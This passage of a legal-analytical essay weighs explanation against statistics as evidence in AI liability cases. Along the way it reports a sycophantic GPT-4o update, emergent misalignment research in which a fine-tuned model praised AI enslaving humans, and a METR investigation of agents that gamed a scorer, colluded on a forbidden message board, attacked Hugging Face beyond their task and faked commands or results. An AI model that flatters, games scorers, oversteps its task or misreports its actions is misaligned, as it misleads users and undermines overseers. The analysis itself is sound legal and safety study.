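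This explanation traces a strange output through the model's internal activity to a fault in its training. The investigators had unusual advantages because they worked for the developer and were looking for a crude mistake in data they could search. A family would need a court order to search that data. If the family found similar faulty data behind the chatbot's reply, they would still have to show that a careful developer would have noticed the fault.

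### Failures that developers explained

One well-documented explanation of harmful chatbot behaviour does not describe the mechanism inside the model. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery.

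OpenAI also reported that some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. Its release checks included no test for flattery, but the other tests and a trial with users looked good. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. A plaintiff could use this account to argue breach without knowing which features in the model had changed. However, the account comes from OpenAI itself, which said only that the changes may have contributed to the flattery.

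It also explains only a few days of conversations. Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, so his family would need other evidence about the version he used. Even a good explanation of one failure may not apply to a similar failure in the same product a month earlier.

Researchers have gone further in explaining a failure that they caused on purpose. Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious advice and praised the idea of AI enslaving humans. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI compared the internal activity of such models before and after the extra training. One feature that had become more active corresponded to morally questionable characters in the original training text. Strengthening it in a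 normal model produced harmful answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the damage.

Suppose a deployer had fine-tuned the chatbot on poor-quality medical advice and it later encouraged a suicide. An expert who found the same feature active would have a plausible mechanism linking the deployer's data to the reply. That would not settle which company was at fault, because the developer's training had created the feature and the deployer's had strengthened it. The publication date could matter more to a claim of breach, because few deployers before 2025 could have foreseen that narrow training would have such broad effects, but a careful one would now test for them.

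### What METR established about OpenAI's agents

Investigators of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face could not rerun or look inside the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

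They still explained much of the agents' behaviour. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and its developers estimated that roughly 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to attack in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and shared what they learned on a message board they were not supposed to have. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in, partly to help the others.

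Much of this account of the agents' motives depends on their written reasoning. That reasoning is more credible here than in the hint experiments because the agents openly described cheating in it and acted consistently with it. They apparently did not expect the scorer to read it. The transcripts were less reliable as a record of actions, since agents had faked commands or results in about 7% of them, though METR found only small tests of this technique. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, and those agents made mistakes.

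The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. One researcher said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's requests, but METR did not investigate this. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account. According to METR, the account mentions every removal that was important to the conclusions.

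Even without filling these gaps, California can argue that OpenAI was careless. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they shared a software repository that did not keep its users apart. OpenAI had also turned off the filters that normally block hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. METR thought the filters would probably have blocked many steps of the attack, though it did not assess them. OpenAI can reply that nobody can measure hacking ability with those filters on. Without any theory of what happened inside the models, a court could weigh that reply against the danger and ask whether stronger isolation should have replaced the filters.

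### Explanation and statistics as alternatives

Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe three ways to hold an AI system accountable: explanation, statistical evidence of how it performs, and theoretical guarantees, like the mathematical proofs behind encryption. No developer can prove mathematically that a chatbot will never encourage suicide, so a court has to rely on explanation, statistics or both.

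They think statistics work best when people can define a bad outcome precisely in advance and count how often it happens, and that explanation is more useful when the goal is hard to specify. By that standard, statistics suit cases where a chatbot tells a man to kill himself, because reviewers will mostly agree on which replies to count. Cases where a chatbot slowly talks someone out of seeing his sister are harder to count, so an explanation of what influenced its replies might be more useful.

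A single output can also be suspicious enough to justify demanding an explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that suddenly leaves an empty road, from which people can reasonably infer an error. The reasoning in *Byrne* is similar, but Doshi-Velez and colleagues use the inference to decide when someone owes an explanation, whereas under the malfunction doctrine a case can go to a jury even if no one ever provides an explanation.

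Statistical evidence can sometimes be enough to assign blame for a particular decision, contrary to what they write. If a defect makes a flagrant reply 1,000 times more common, it almost certainly caused any given flagrant reply from the defective model, even if nobody has traced the mechanism. A family could establish the defect by showing that a monitor would have stopped most such replies at little cost.

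Explaining why a model produced a harmful output may not show that the model was defective. An expert might show exactly how a chatbot's features for agreement led it to endorse a man's despair, and then find the same features in every careful developer's model. The man's family would know the mechanism but would still need evidence that someone could have built a safer chatbot.

An explanation would add most where the statistics are nearly balanced. For example, if a defect only doubles a chatbot's error rate, the cook cannot tell from the rate whether the defect caused the food poisoning. If an expert could identify the faulty mechanism, disable it, and show that the chatbot then reliably gave the right storage time, the cook would have strong evidence that the defect caused the error. But the expert would need a method that worked on the cook's own question, and attribution graphs often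 give no satisfying explanation.
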